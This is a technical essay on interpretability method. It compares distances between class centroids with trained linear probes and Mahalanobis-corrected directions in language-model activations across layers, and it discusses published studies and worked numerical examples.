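# Distances between class centroids across layers as a check on trained probes

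## Activations, centroids and trained probes

A neural network turns its input into a series of long lists of numbers before it produces an output. To find out whether a network represents some category, such as whether a statement is true or false, researchers look for the category in those numbers. They usually train a second, much simpler model, called a probe, to predict the category from the numbers. An easier method is to average the numbers over all examples of each class and measure the distance between the averages. Some researchers do both at every layer of the network and use the distance to check the probe, because averaging requires no training. Others put more trust in the probe, and still others want to correct the distance for how widely the examples scatter.

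Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, applied both measures to the same data. They took 1,128 questions from educational datasets, each labeled with one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions by the kind of thinking they demand, from remembering a fact to creating something new. They fed the questions to four open-weight language models and looked for the six levels in the models' activations.

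### From a text to one vector per layer

All four models are transformers, the architecture behind most current chatbots. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 to 36 of them in these models. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, while the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. With h(ℓ) for the vector after layer ℓ:

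h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the vector at any layer as the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. (This leaves out a normalisation step, which rescales the vector before it enters each part.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The residual stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. An activation here means the residual-stream vector at a given layer, which has 2,560 or 4,096 numbers depending on which of the four models it comes from.

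Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the difference between two class centroids at layer 20 equals the difference between their average embeddings plus the differences between their average outputs at each of the twenty layers. An early difference therefore persists unless later layers cancel it. The vectors also get longer with depth, exponentially in several models according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), which makes distances at different layers harder to compare.

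### Which token to read

A question of fifteen tokens has fifteen vectors at every layer, but class averages and probes both require one vector per question. Raimondi and Gabbrielli use the last token's vector. In models of this type, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole question.

An alternative to using the last token's activation is to average activations over all tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that averaging preserves a signal that runs through the whole text but dilutes one that only a few tokens carry. The last token can be a poor choice because it may be a full stop. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports poorer results from the last token when trying to capture which language a text is in, and attributes them to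 punctuation and position.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules for reducing many vectors to one, across 17 concepts and three models. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The last token averaged 0.7640 and the best rule 0.7799. That gap is small, but it widened to between 0.042 and 0.113 on the six concepts of middling difficulty. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the effect of the rule depends on the concept. Averaging over tokens lowered the AUROC for truthfulness by 0.007 to 0.016 and raised it for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, though the gains for sentiment were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that sentiment is spread over a whole review, which seems right.

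Sadeghi and Becker point out, in discussing directions, that the vectors at intermediate tokens have their own class means and spread. This also applies to centroids. Distances between centroids at the last token and between centroids of token averages are computed from different sets of vectors, so there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

### Centroids and spread

The centroid of a class at a layer is the coordinate-by-coordinate average of the activation vectors of all its examples there. The centroid distance is the Euclidean distance between two centroids at the same layer, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Raimondi and Gabbrielli compute this distance for each pair of neighbouring Bloom levels, giving five distances per layer.

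The within-class covariance measures how the members of a class spread around their centroid, which the centroid alone doesn't show. It is a square table with one row and one column per coordinate. Each diagonal entry is a variance, the average squared deviation from the centroid along one coordinate. Each off-diagonal entry shows whether two coordinates deviate together. With two classes, researchers usually average the two tables, weighted by class size. The sum of the diagonal, called the trace, is the average squared distance of an example from its own centroid, so its square root is a typical distance from the centroid.

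These quantities have no natural unit. Sadeghi and Becker report the trace divided by the number of dimensions as about 0.01 in Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Google's Gemma-3-12B. A typical deviation along one coordinate is thus about 0.1 in LLaMA and 60 to 85 in Gemma, so a centroid distance of 10 would be large in LLaMA but negligible in Gemma.

The trace also doesn't describe the shape of the cloud. A cloud is isotropic if it spreads equally in every direction, and anisotropic otherwise. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) defines a cloud as isotropic if its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix, with equal variances on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two clouds can have the same trace even if one is round and the other is long and thin. Whether two long, thin clouds overlap depends on whether they lie side by side or end to end.

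Some authors use "anisotropy" to mean that the vectors of random tokens all point roughly the same way, and they measure it by the average cosine of the angle between pairs. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) distinguishes this from unequal spread. A perfectly round cloud far from the origin has equal spread in every direction, but its vectors nearly all point the same way. Here isotropy always means equal spread.

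### The trained probe

A probing classifier is a model that predicts some property from the internal vectors of another model, which stays unchanged (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The idea of putting a linear probe at every layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016).

The most common kind is logistic regression. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) gives its form as

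probability of the class = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights with one weight per coordinate, b is a single number, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means searching for the w and b that give the correct labels of the training examples the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probability is exactly one half wherever w·h + b = 0. In two dimensions that is a straight line, in three a plane, and in 4,096 a flat boundary that nobody can picture but that works the same way. With six classes, each class gets a w and b of its own and the highest score wins.

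The probe's accuracy on its own training examples is not very informative. Raimondi and Gabbrielli have 1,128 examples in at least 2,560 dimensions, and when dimensions outnumber examples, a flat boundary can almost always split the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore report held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used for fitting. Raimondi and Gabbrielli divide their questions into six parts of 188, fit on five, test on the sixth, and rotate so that every question is tested once. Their probes reach about 90%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A classifier that uses only word frequencies reaches 73%, so much of the probes' accuracy may come from the wording of the questions.

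### Six points at two layers

Suppose a network has activations of only two numbers, and a researcher feeds it three inputs of class A and three of class B.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (0, 3), (1, 0), (2, 3) | (0, 9), (3, 0), (6, 9) |
| Class B | (3, 3), (4, 0), (5, 3) | (5, 9), (8, 0), (11, 9) |
| Centroid of A | (1, 2) | (3, 6) |
| Centroid of B | (4, 2) | (8, 6) |
| Centroid distance | 3 | 5 |
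| Within-class variance, horizontal | 2/3 | 6 |
| Within-class variance, vertical | 2 | 18 |
| Trace | 8/3 | 24 |
| Best straight line | 6 of 6 correct | 5 of 6 correct |

At layer 1, class A consists of the points (0, 3), (1, 0) and (2, 3), so its centroid is (1, 2). The horizontal deviations from the centroid are −1, 0 and 1, whose squares average 2/3, and the vertical deviations are 1, −2 and 1, whose squares average 2. Class B has the same shape shifted three units to the right, so its centroid is (4, 2) and the distance between the centroids is 3. A vertical line at 2.5 separates the classes, with A on the left and B on the right.

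At layer 2 the centroids are further apart, 5 instead of 3, but the classes are harder to separate because the scatter grew more than the distance. The distance between centroids grew by two thirds, while a typical point's distance from its centroid tripled, from 1.6 at layer 1 to 4.9 at layer 2. Along the top row the points now run A, B, A, B from left to right, so no straight line can separate the classes. A vertical line at 7 classifies five of the six points correctly, while the line halfway between the centroids, at 5.5, classifies only four correctly. At both layers, each class's vertical variance is three times its horizontal variance, which helps here because the classes differ horizontally, where the points are less spread out.

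The scores in the last row are computed on the same six points used to place the line, so they are not held-out accuracies. The line at 2.5 would misclassify a new class B input at (2, 1) in layer 1, but only a held-out test would count that error.

### What "the representation separates the categories" can mean

Saying that a layer separates two classes can mean that their average activations differ. By this standard, the toy network separates A from B at both layers, and more at the second.

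It can also mean that a linear boundary can tell the classes apart, and in that sense layer 1 does better. The two meanings are loosely connected. If a linear boundary sorts every example correctly, the class averages must differ, because they lie on opposite sides of the boundary, but the difference can be small. If the boundary makes some errors, the averages can be equal. For example, if class A has points at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and class B has points at 1, 1 and −2, both classes average zero, yet a cut at zero sorts four of the six points correctly.

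The third meaning is that the network uses the difference. Suppose everything after layer 1 in the toy network depends only on the second coordinate. Both classes have second coordinates 3, 0 and 3, so the network's output cannot depend on the horizontal gap between them, however easily a probe finds it. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and network a main limitation of the method. Researchers fit the probe after the network is finished, and the probe's success shows only that activations correlate with labels.

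In real networks, probes can find directions that hardly affect behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small transformers that process strings of balanced brackets. Probes could read off how deeply nested a bracket was, but deleting the directions they had found hardly changed the networks' behaviour. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer vectors, although swapping those vectors between images flipped the model's answer.

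Deletion and swapping are the two standard tests of whether a network uses a probe's direction w. To delete, the experimenter subtracts each activation's component along w and checks whether the output changes. To swap, the experimenter copies that component from an input that has the property into the processing of an input that lacks it. Barez and colleagues point out that deletion gives stronger evidence when the output changes than when it doesn't. A large change suggests that the network relied on the deleted component, provided the deletion removed nothing else. If the output doesn't change, the network may still have used that component, because it may hold the same information elsewhere.

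The three main approaches to centroids and probes measure different things. Centroid distance measures how far apart the class averages are, while a trained probe tests whether a linear boundary works on held-out examples. Corrected distances, such as the Mahalanobis distance, also account for the spread around the averages, which gives some indication of how well a boundary could do. None of the three shows whether the network uses the difference, so researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out.

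## The case for centroid distance as a check on probes

A trained probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as the network. Belinkov writes it as a function of the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the labeled examples used to train the probe. In his example, a probe scores 87.8%. We can't tell from that number alone whether the score is high or low, or how much of it is due to the probe. Probes can recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights.

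A probe's accuracy can also vary by chance between training runs. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) repeatedly trained the same classifier to sort prepositions by meaning, and its accuracy varied by as much as 8% between runs. This problem applies mostly to probes that are themselves neural networks. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so its runs should agree, but its score still depends on the choice of penalty and training examples.

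Centroid distance appeals to researchers because it takes the probe out of the measurement.

### Probes that memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed clearly that a probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates current transformers, to label every word in a collection of English sentences with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

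Hewitt and Liang then replaced the real tags with random ones, giving each distinct word one tag that stayed the same in every sentence. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as an adverb throughout. Nothing in English makes "dog" an adverb, so a probe can only get this right by recognising the word from its vector and memorising its tag. They call this a control task, and they call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones its selectivity.

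| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are practically tied on the real tags. But the large neural network also gets 92.8% of the random tags right, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. A probe that can memorise an arbitrary tag for nearly every word could have memorised the real tags too. The linear probe memorises less, but it still gets 71.2% of the random tags right, which is a lot for a kind of probe that most researchers consider safe.

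The usual ways to keep probes simple didn't reliably help. Dropout, the most popular, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It lowered the selectivity of a network with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better. Training on fewer sentences also worked for parts of speech, but it greatly reduced accuracy on a second task, predicting which word each word depends on.

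Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers matters most here, because researchers use centroid distances to compare layers. Probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can memorise more easily on the first layer because words are easier to identify there. Probe accuracy can therefore peak at the layer where words are easiest to identify, even if the property is clearer in another layer.

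Subtracting the control score doesn't fully solve the problem. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the ideal strategy is just to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) turns the probing task into a prompt for the language model. This method was the least able to learn a task by itself in the paper's other tests, but it still got 74.48% of the random tags right. That is only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Some of its success on random tags must come from the activations, since they identify the word.

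*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe increases that number. This measure removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity, but Belinkov points out that the result still depends on which probe the researcher picks.

Control tasks remain in use, and Barez and colleagues present them as the way to distinguish a probe's own capacity from information in the activations. Belinkov thought it unclear how to extend them from single words to whole sentences, but researchers have since adapted them to other settings. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will correct its answer to a question. Earlier states do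 so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### An average has nothing to tune

Computing a centroid involves no optimiser, penalty, stopping rule or random seed, so two researchers with the same activations and labels will get the same distance.

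Another advantage of centroid distances is that they shrink towards zero when a researcher shuffles the labels of a large set of examples. Each class becomes a random sample of the whole set, so its centroid lands near the overall average. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) makes a similar point about using centroids to classify. With shuffled labels, a centroid classifier performs near chance, while a trained linear classifier can fit arbitrary labels as long as the data remain separable.

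Held-out accuracy catches much of this kind of overfitting, but Hewitt and Liang's 92.8% is a score on held-out sentences. The probe could use what it had memorised because the same words appear there. Centroids have this problem too. When "the" is assigned a random tag, that tag's centroid moves towards the vectors for "the" because the word is so common. Held-out testing works best when each example is a separate text, as in the Bloom's taxonomy study.

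As a check on a probe, the argument goes like this. Suppose a probe reaches 90% at layer 4 only because it is flexible. Then there is no reason for the class averages to move apart at layer 4. If they do start to move apart there, the probe's flexibility can't be the reason, because the averages don't involve the probe. (Both measures still use the same activations and labels, so it remains to be seen how independent they are.)

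In 2021, Zhou and Srikumar introduced DirectProbe, a method for studying representations without classifiers. It starts with every example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the merged cluster would overlap with a cluster of another label. If it ends up with one cluster per label, linear boundaries can separate the labels. They applied it to every layer of BERT, an early transformer, on five language tasks. The smallest gap between clusters rose and then fell with depth, much like the accuracy of the best classifier they found. The gaps also predicted the classifier's errors. On a task with 45 pairs of labels, the 20 closest pairs accounted for 93.2% of them.

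But DirectProbe still uses a classifier to measure the gap between two clusters. Zhou and Srikumar train a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin. The gap depends on a few examples at the edges of the clusters, whereas centroid distance depends equally on all examples and requires no training.

### Bloom's taxonomy in four models

Raimondi and Gabbrielli applied this reasoning in their study of Bloom's taxonomy. They took their questions from a set of queries from students in computer science courses and from EduQG, a set of multiple-choice questions with expert labels. The levels came with the datasets. After downsampling, each of the six levels had 188 questions, with an average length of 13 words.

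Raimondi and Gabbrielli trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Gemma-3-4B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama. Accuracy started well above chance, rose over the early layers and then stayed roughly flat. They defined the "Cognitive Separability Onset" as the first layer with at least 90% accuracy, which was layer 2 in Qwen, layer 4 in Llama and DeepSeek, and layer 11 in Gemma. They acknowledge that the 90% threshold is a convention. They compare the models at layer 5, which is six layers too early for Gemma by their own criterion.

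The probes' mistakes were mostly between neighboring levels, such as Analyze and Evaluate. The exception was confusion between Apply and Create, which aren't adjacent. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect this is because both kinds of question tend to be phrased as instructions. That is a reasonable guess, but it also suggests that the probes' predictions depend on phrasing.

Two classifiers trained on the text alone show how much phrasing could explain. One used word frequencies and got 73%. The other used sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that summarise a sentence's meaning, and got 62%. Some verbs indicate the level of a question. For example, "define" suggests Remember and "design" suggests Create. The 17-point gap between 73% and 90% is the evidence that the models' activations contain more than vocabulary, though a text classifier that took word order into account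 might close some of it. Question length is probably not the explanation, although the test for length differences between levels gave p = 0.053, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

The paper then measures the distances between neighboring centroids. In Llama, these distances are small in the early layers, rise sharply from about layer 5 and keep growing with depth. The paper reports the same pattern for the other three models. Because the distances are computed without a classifier, it calls the analysis "entirely probe-independent" and concludes that the separation is a property of the network's geometry, not an artifact of the linear probe. It also concludes that deeper layers amplify the distinctions between levels, even though probe accuracy has stopped rising by then.

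The first conclusion is the more persuasive. The rise in distance begins at roughly the depth where the probes start to do well, at least in Llama, and the probes' flexibility can't have caused the rise. But Raimondi and Gabbrielli don't report how widely the questions of each level scatter around their centroid or how long the activation vectors are at each layer. If the vectors simply get longer, the distances will grow too. They cite Hewitt and Liang but run no control task of that kind, and they don't report distances for shuffled labels, which would show how far apart six random groups of 188 questions end up at each layer.

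The study also includes a steering experiment meant to test whether the model uses the levels. Raimondi and Gabbrielli took the vector from the centroid of a lower level to the centroid of Create, multiplied it by a strength α and added it to the activations at one layer while the model was running. They then used the trained probe to classify the changed activations by level. The predicted level rose by 1 to 1.5 on average, and by more with a larger α.

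This result was close to guaranteed. The probe gives each level a score, and its score for Create minus its score for the lower level is a linear function of the activation, plus a constant. If the probe classifies both centroids correctly, this difference is positive at the Create centroid and negative at the lower one, so moving any activation in the direction from the lower centroid to the Create centroid must increase it. At the layer where the vector was added, the test therefore mainly confirms that the probe's direction for Create is consistent with the centroids. The outcome is less certain at later layers, but the residual stream carries the added vector forward.

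Raimondi and Gabbrielli acknowledge that a shift in the probe's prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim. They know of no reliable tool for assigning Bloom levels to model-generated text, so they read some of the outputs themselves. With moderate steering at layer 5, the output changed from a list of differences between two graphs to a question about how to interpret the data. With steering at layer 20, the output became strings of repeated words, yet the probe's prediction still moved up toward "Create". The probe's prediction is therefore not a good measure of whether steering worked. The test also covered only one model.

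### Classifying by the nearest centroid

If class averages reflect something real about a network, they should be useful for sorting new examples. The nearest-centroid classifier is the obvious way to try this. For centroids a and b, an activation h is closer to a exactly when

(a − b)·h > (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²) / 2

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. This is a linear boundary, as in logistic regression, but the weights are simply the difference between the two averages. Nobody searches for better ones. When such a rigid rule works on new examples, the credit goes mostly to the activations. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, chose it for this reason. If even a rudimentary classifier does well, they argue, the hidden states must contain the information.

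Cho and colleagues' method, Hidden Calibration, is for prompts that show a language model several labeled texts and then ask it to label another. Normally the model's answer is the label word, such as "positive" or "negative", that it gives the highest probability. Hidden Calibration instead averages the last hidden states of 16 prompts per class to get a centroid for each class, then gives a new prompt the label of the nearest centroid. Across six models and ten datasets, this beat the strongest existing method by about 20%, and in a separate test on one model it still performed best with a single example per class. Cho and colleagues argue that their method is simpler than a linear probe and needs fewer examples, but their main experiments compare it only with methods that use output probabilities. The results show that centroids can classify, but not whether they do it as well as a trained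 probe.

In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) used centroids to judge whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem was correct. For each solution, they subtracted the activations at the start of the model's reasoning from those at the end, at every layer. They averaged these differences separately for 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to get two centroids. They classified a new solution as correct if its difference was closer to the "correct" centroid, with the distance averaged over all layers.

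On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, this rule correctly judged 80.9% of the solutions by a small model called Nemotron-1.5B. GPT-4o, which judged the same solutions by reading the final answers, got 58.6%. Always giving the same verdict would have scored at most 55%, so the centroids clearly help for Nemotron. For a stronger model, Polaris-4B, the rule got 81.1%, but about 79% of Polaris's solutions were correct, so always answering "correct" would have done nearly as well.

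Centroid distances also helped to choose among solutions. When Nemotron attempted each AIME 2024 problem 64 times, a majority vote over all attempts gave the right answer to 56.7% of the problems. A vote over only the 16 attempts closest to the "correct" centroid gave the right answer to 70.0%, or four more of the 30 problems.

CLUE was weaker on questions from fields such as law, physics and finance, where it correctly classified 60.4% of Nemotron's solutions as right or wrong. About 68% of those solutions seem to have been wrong, in which case always answering "incorrect" would have been right more often. CLUE also did little for models that had learned to reason by imitating worked solutions, but helped more with models that had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Liang and colleagues think this is because imitation never shows a model what a wrong solution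 looks like.

Liang and colleagues also plot the distance between the two centroids at each layer. The distance grows with depth and usually peaks in the final layers. They interpret this as a stronger signal of correctness, much as Raimondi and Gabbrielli interpret their own curves. But Liang and colleagues' accuracy figures come from all layers together, so they don't show that the final layers predict correctness best.

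Avidan and colleagues tested centroid classifiers most broadly, on 36 models of images, sound and text. They scaled each centroid to length one, took its dot product with an activation, and picked the class with the highest result. They also trained a linear support vector machine on 90% of the data and tested both methods on the rest. The support vector machine was ahead by an average of 4.7 percentage points for images, 6.3 for language models that predict the next word, and 8.8 for sound. It was ahead by 12.1 points for language models that fill in a masked word, a gap Avidan and colleagues can't explain. In most of these models, then, centroids recover most of what a trained linear classifier can.

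This is the best evidence that centroids deserve attention, but it is weaker evidence for the distances between them. A classifier's accuracy depends on how the examples scatter, which centroid distance ignores. Cho and colleagues measured both and found that as they put more labeled texts into the prompt, the examples of each class bunched more tightly. The centroids often moved closer together too, at least at first. Cho and colleagues also tracked the overlap between classes in OPT-2.7B, and it shrank as the prompts grew. Someone looking only at centroid distance could easily have concluded that the classes were becoming harder to tell apart.

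Avidan and colleagues showed that a centroid classifier's accuracy can change while the distances between centroids stay the same. They took the activations of Llama-3.1-8B just before it predicted a word, for 320 different words, and their classifier identified the next word 55% of the time. They then rotated each word's cloud of points in a random direction around its own centroid, which left every centroid in place, and accuracy rose to 100%. In the original activations, much of the scatter runs towards the centroids of competing words, and a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions turns nearly all of it away from them.

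## The case for trained classifiers

Supporters of trained classifiers conclude from results like Avidan and colleagues' rotation experiment that the separation between two classes depends on how widely their examples scatter as well as on how far apart their averages are, because both affect how much the classes overlap. A trained classifier's held-out error reflects both, since every example on the wrong side of the boundary counts as an error, while centroid distance measures only the gap between the averages.

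Researchers use "separation" in both senses. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, fitted linear support vector machines at every layer of 11 language models to distinguish abstracts from six scientific fields. They call two fields separable if a flat boundary can split them. Most of the 15 pairs of fields were separable, and the usual exception was computer science and electrical engineering. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, use "separation" to mean distance. They instructed four models to support or refute a statement and measured how far apart the activations were just before a true and a false completion. Adding background text to the prompt generally increased this distance, which they describe as greater separation between true and false. But if the scatter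 within each group grew by the same factor, the true completions became no easier to tell from the false ones.

### The accuracy of a linear rule

The argument can be made exact for Gaussian classes. Suppose the activations of classes A and B follow Gaussian distributions (multidimensional bell curves) with centroids a and b and the same covariance matrix S, and that the classes are equally common. Let d = a − b, so the centroid distance is the length of d.

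A linear rule gives each activation h a score w·h and predicts A if the score is above a threshold. Within each class the scores follow an ordinary bell curve with variance w·Sw, and the averages of the two curves are w·d apart. Because the curves are equally wide and the classes equally common, the best threshold is halfway between the averages, at a distance of w·d/2 from each. The rule misclassifies an example only if its score strays further than that towards the other class. So

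accuracy = Φ( w·d / (2√(w·Sw)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

The nearest-centroid rule has weights w = d, which gives

accuracy of the nearest-centroid rule = Φ( d·d / (2√(d·Sd)) )

To find the best weights, stretch the activation space until each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Statisticians call this whitening. Now every direction has the same scatter, so the best weights simply point along the difference between the whitened centroids. The length D of that difference satisfies

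D² = d·S⁻¹d

where S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. Since the standard deviation is now 1, the accuracy is

accuracy of the best linear rule = Φ(D/2)

In the original coordinates, these best weights are w = S⁻¹d. *High dimensional gaussian classification* (2008) gives the same rule, with the threshold at the midpoint between the two centroids.

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, it can easily be computed by hand by dividing each coordinate of d by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root. In the six-point example from the first section, the Mahalanobis distance falls from 3.7 at layer 1 to 2.0 at layer 2, even though the centroid distance grows. This agrees with the result for the best straight line, which also did worse at layer 2.

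Under these assumptions, no curved boundary does better either. The log odds that h belongs to A rather than B are S⁻¹d·(h − m), where m is the midpoint between the centroids. The terms with squares of h cancel because both classes have the same covariance. If the covariances differ, those terms remain and the best boundary is curved, so Φ(D/2) is no longer exact.

### Standard deviations of 10 and 1

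Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, and each class has a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. The formulas give these results for three possible differences between the centroids.

| Difference between centroids | Centroid distance | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-centroid accuracy | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0.4 | 58% | 58% |
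| (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 98% | 98% |
| (4, 4) | 5.7 | 4.02 | 65% | 98% |

If the centroids are 4 apart along the wide axis, the threshold is only a fifth of a standard deviation from each, so the classes overlap almost completely and accuracy is 58%. The same distance along the narrow axis puts the threshold two standard deviations from each centroid, and accuracy is 98%. The centroids would have to be 40 apart along the wide axis to reach that accuracy.

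When the centroids differ by (4, 4) instead of (0, 4), they are further apart, but the accuracy of the nearest-centroid rule drops from 98% to 65%. This rule weights the two coordinates equally, so the large scatter along the first obscures the clear difference along the second. The best rule uses weights of 0.04 and 4, which nearly ignore the first coordinate, and its accuracy stays at 98%.

I should not leave the impression that this gap is typical.

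For these two standard deviations, the nearest-centroid rule does worst when the difference between the centroids is split evenly between the axes. It then keeps only a fifth of the Mahalanobis distance.

### Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression

Ronald Fisher arrived at the same weights in 1936 without assuming bell curves. He wanted to tell species of iris apart by combining several measurements of each flower into one score. His criterion was that the class averages of the score should differ as much as possible relative to the scatter within each class. That means choosing w to maximise

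(w·d)² / (w·Sw)

This ratio is four times the square of the quantity inside Φ in the accuracy formula, so the same weights, S⁻¹d, maximise both. The resulting score is Fisher's linear discriminant.

Fisher's weights point in the same direction as d if the scatter is isotropic, because dividing every coordinate by the same variance doesn't change a vector's direction. They also point in that direction if d lies along a principal axis of the cloud, as (4, 0) and (0, 4) do. In both cases the nearest-centroid rule is already the best linear rule, so training can't improve on it.

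If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, logistic regression finds Fisher's direction given enough data, without computing a covariance matrix. The log-odds are then a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, which is the form logistic regression assumes. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that on real activations, similarity scores between probes hardly changed when Fisher's formula replaced logistic regression as the reference, with correlations above 0.99 in all eight conditions. But Sadeghi and Becker point out that if there are fewer examples than dimensions and the classes are separable, a lightly penalised logistic regression approaches the boundary with the widest margin instead.

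The penalty also connects logistic regression to the nearest-centroid rule. When the penalty is very heavy and the classes are the same size, the weights are close to zero and point roughly along the difference between the class averages. Changing the strength of the penalty can therefore take logistic regression from something close to the nearest-centroid direction to a boundary that fits every training example.

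### Both rules on the same activations

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at every layer of six language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using six two-class datasets on subjects including sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech. The classifiers were the nearest-centroid rule and two versions of logistic regression, one with a penalty tuned on validation examples and one with a preset penalty. All used the last token's activation and the same five random splits into training, validation and test examples.

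The table gives test accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over all layers.

| Dataset | Nearest centroid | Logistic regression, preset penalty | Logistic regression, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| STSA (sentiment) | 83.8% | 90.0% | 91.9% |
| Cities | 88.4% | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| Common | 66.9% | 65.5% | 71.4% |
| CounterFact | 68.2% | 76.1% | 80.0% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 66.6% | 67.6% | 75.0% |
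| Sarcasm | 82.7% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Average | 76.1% | 80.3% | 83.8% |

Averaged across layers, tuned logistic regression scored higher than the nearest-centroid rule in all 36 combinations of model and dataset, by a mean of 7.15 percentage points. When each method used its best layer, the gap shrank to 3.96 points, and on Cities the nearest-centroid rule was slightly ahead in two of the Qwen models. The nearest-centroid rule therefore does well at layers where the classes are easiest to tell apart but falls further behind at others, which is a problem for using centroids to compare layers.

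Tuning accounts for much of the advantage. With the preset penalty, logistic regression was only about 3.6 points ahead of the nearest-centroid rule on average across layers, and about 0.9 points ahead at the best layer. In 7 of the 36 combinations, mostly on the Common dataset, its layer average was lower than the nearest-centroid rule's. A researcher who trains a probe with default settings may therefore get a classifier that performs worse than the nearest-centroid rule.

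Gao and colleagues' classifiers differ in several ways at once. Sadeghi and Becker isolated the correction for scatter. They computed a family of directions

w = (S + λI)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix. Every member starts from the same difference d between the centroids. If λ is very large, w points along d, and as λ shrinks, the covariance matters more. (They couldn't set λ to zero, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse.) They measured λ in units of the average within-class variance per dimension, which makes values comparable across models with very different scales.

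They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, at a layer slightly before the middle of each. On held-out examples, directions with λ near 1 in these units reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the plain difference between the centroids reached only 0.60 to 0.89. If the scores follow bell curves, these ranges correspond to accuracies of about 89 to 93% and about 57 to 81%. Both directions use the same centroids, so the correction for scatter explains the whole gap.

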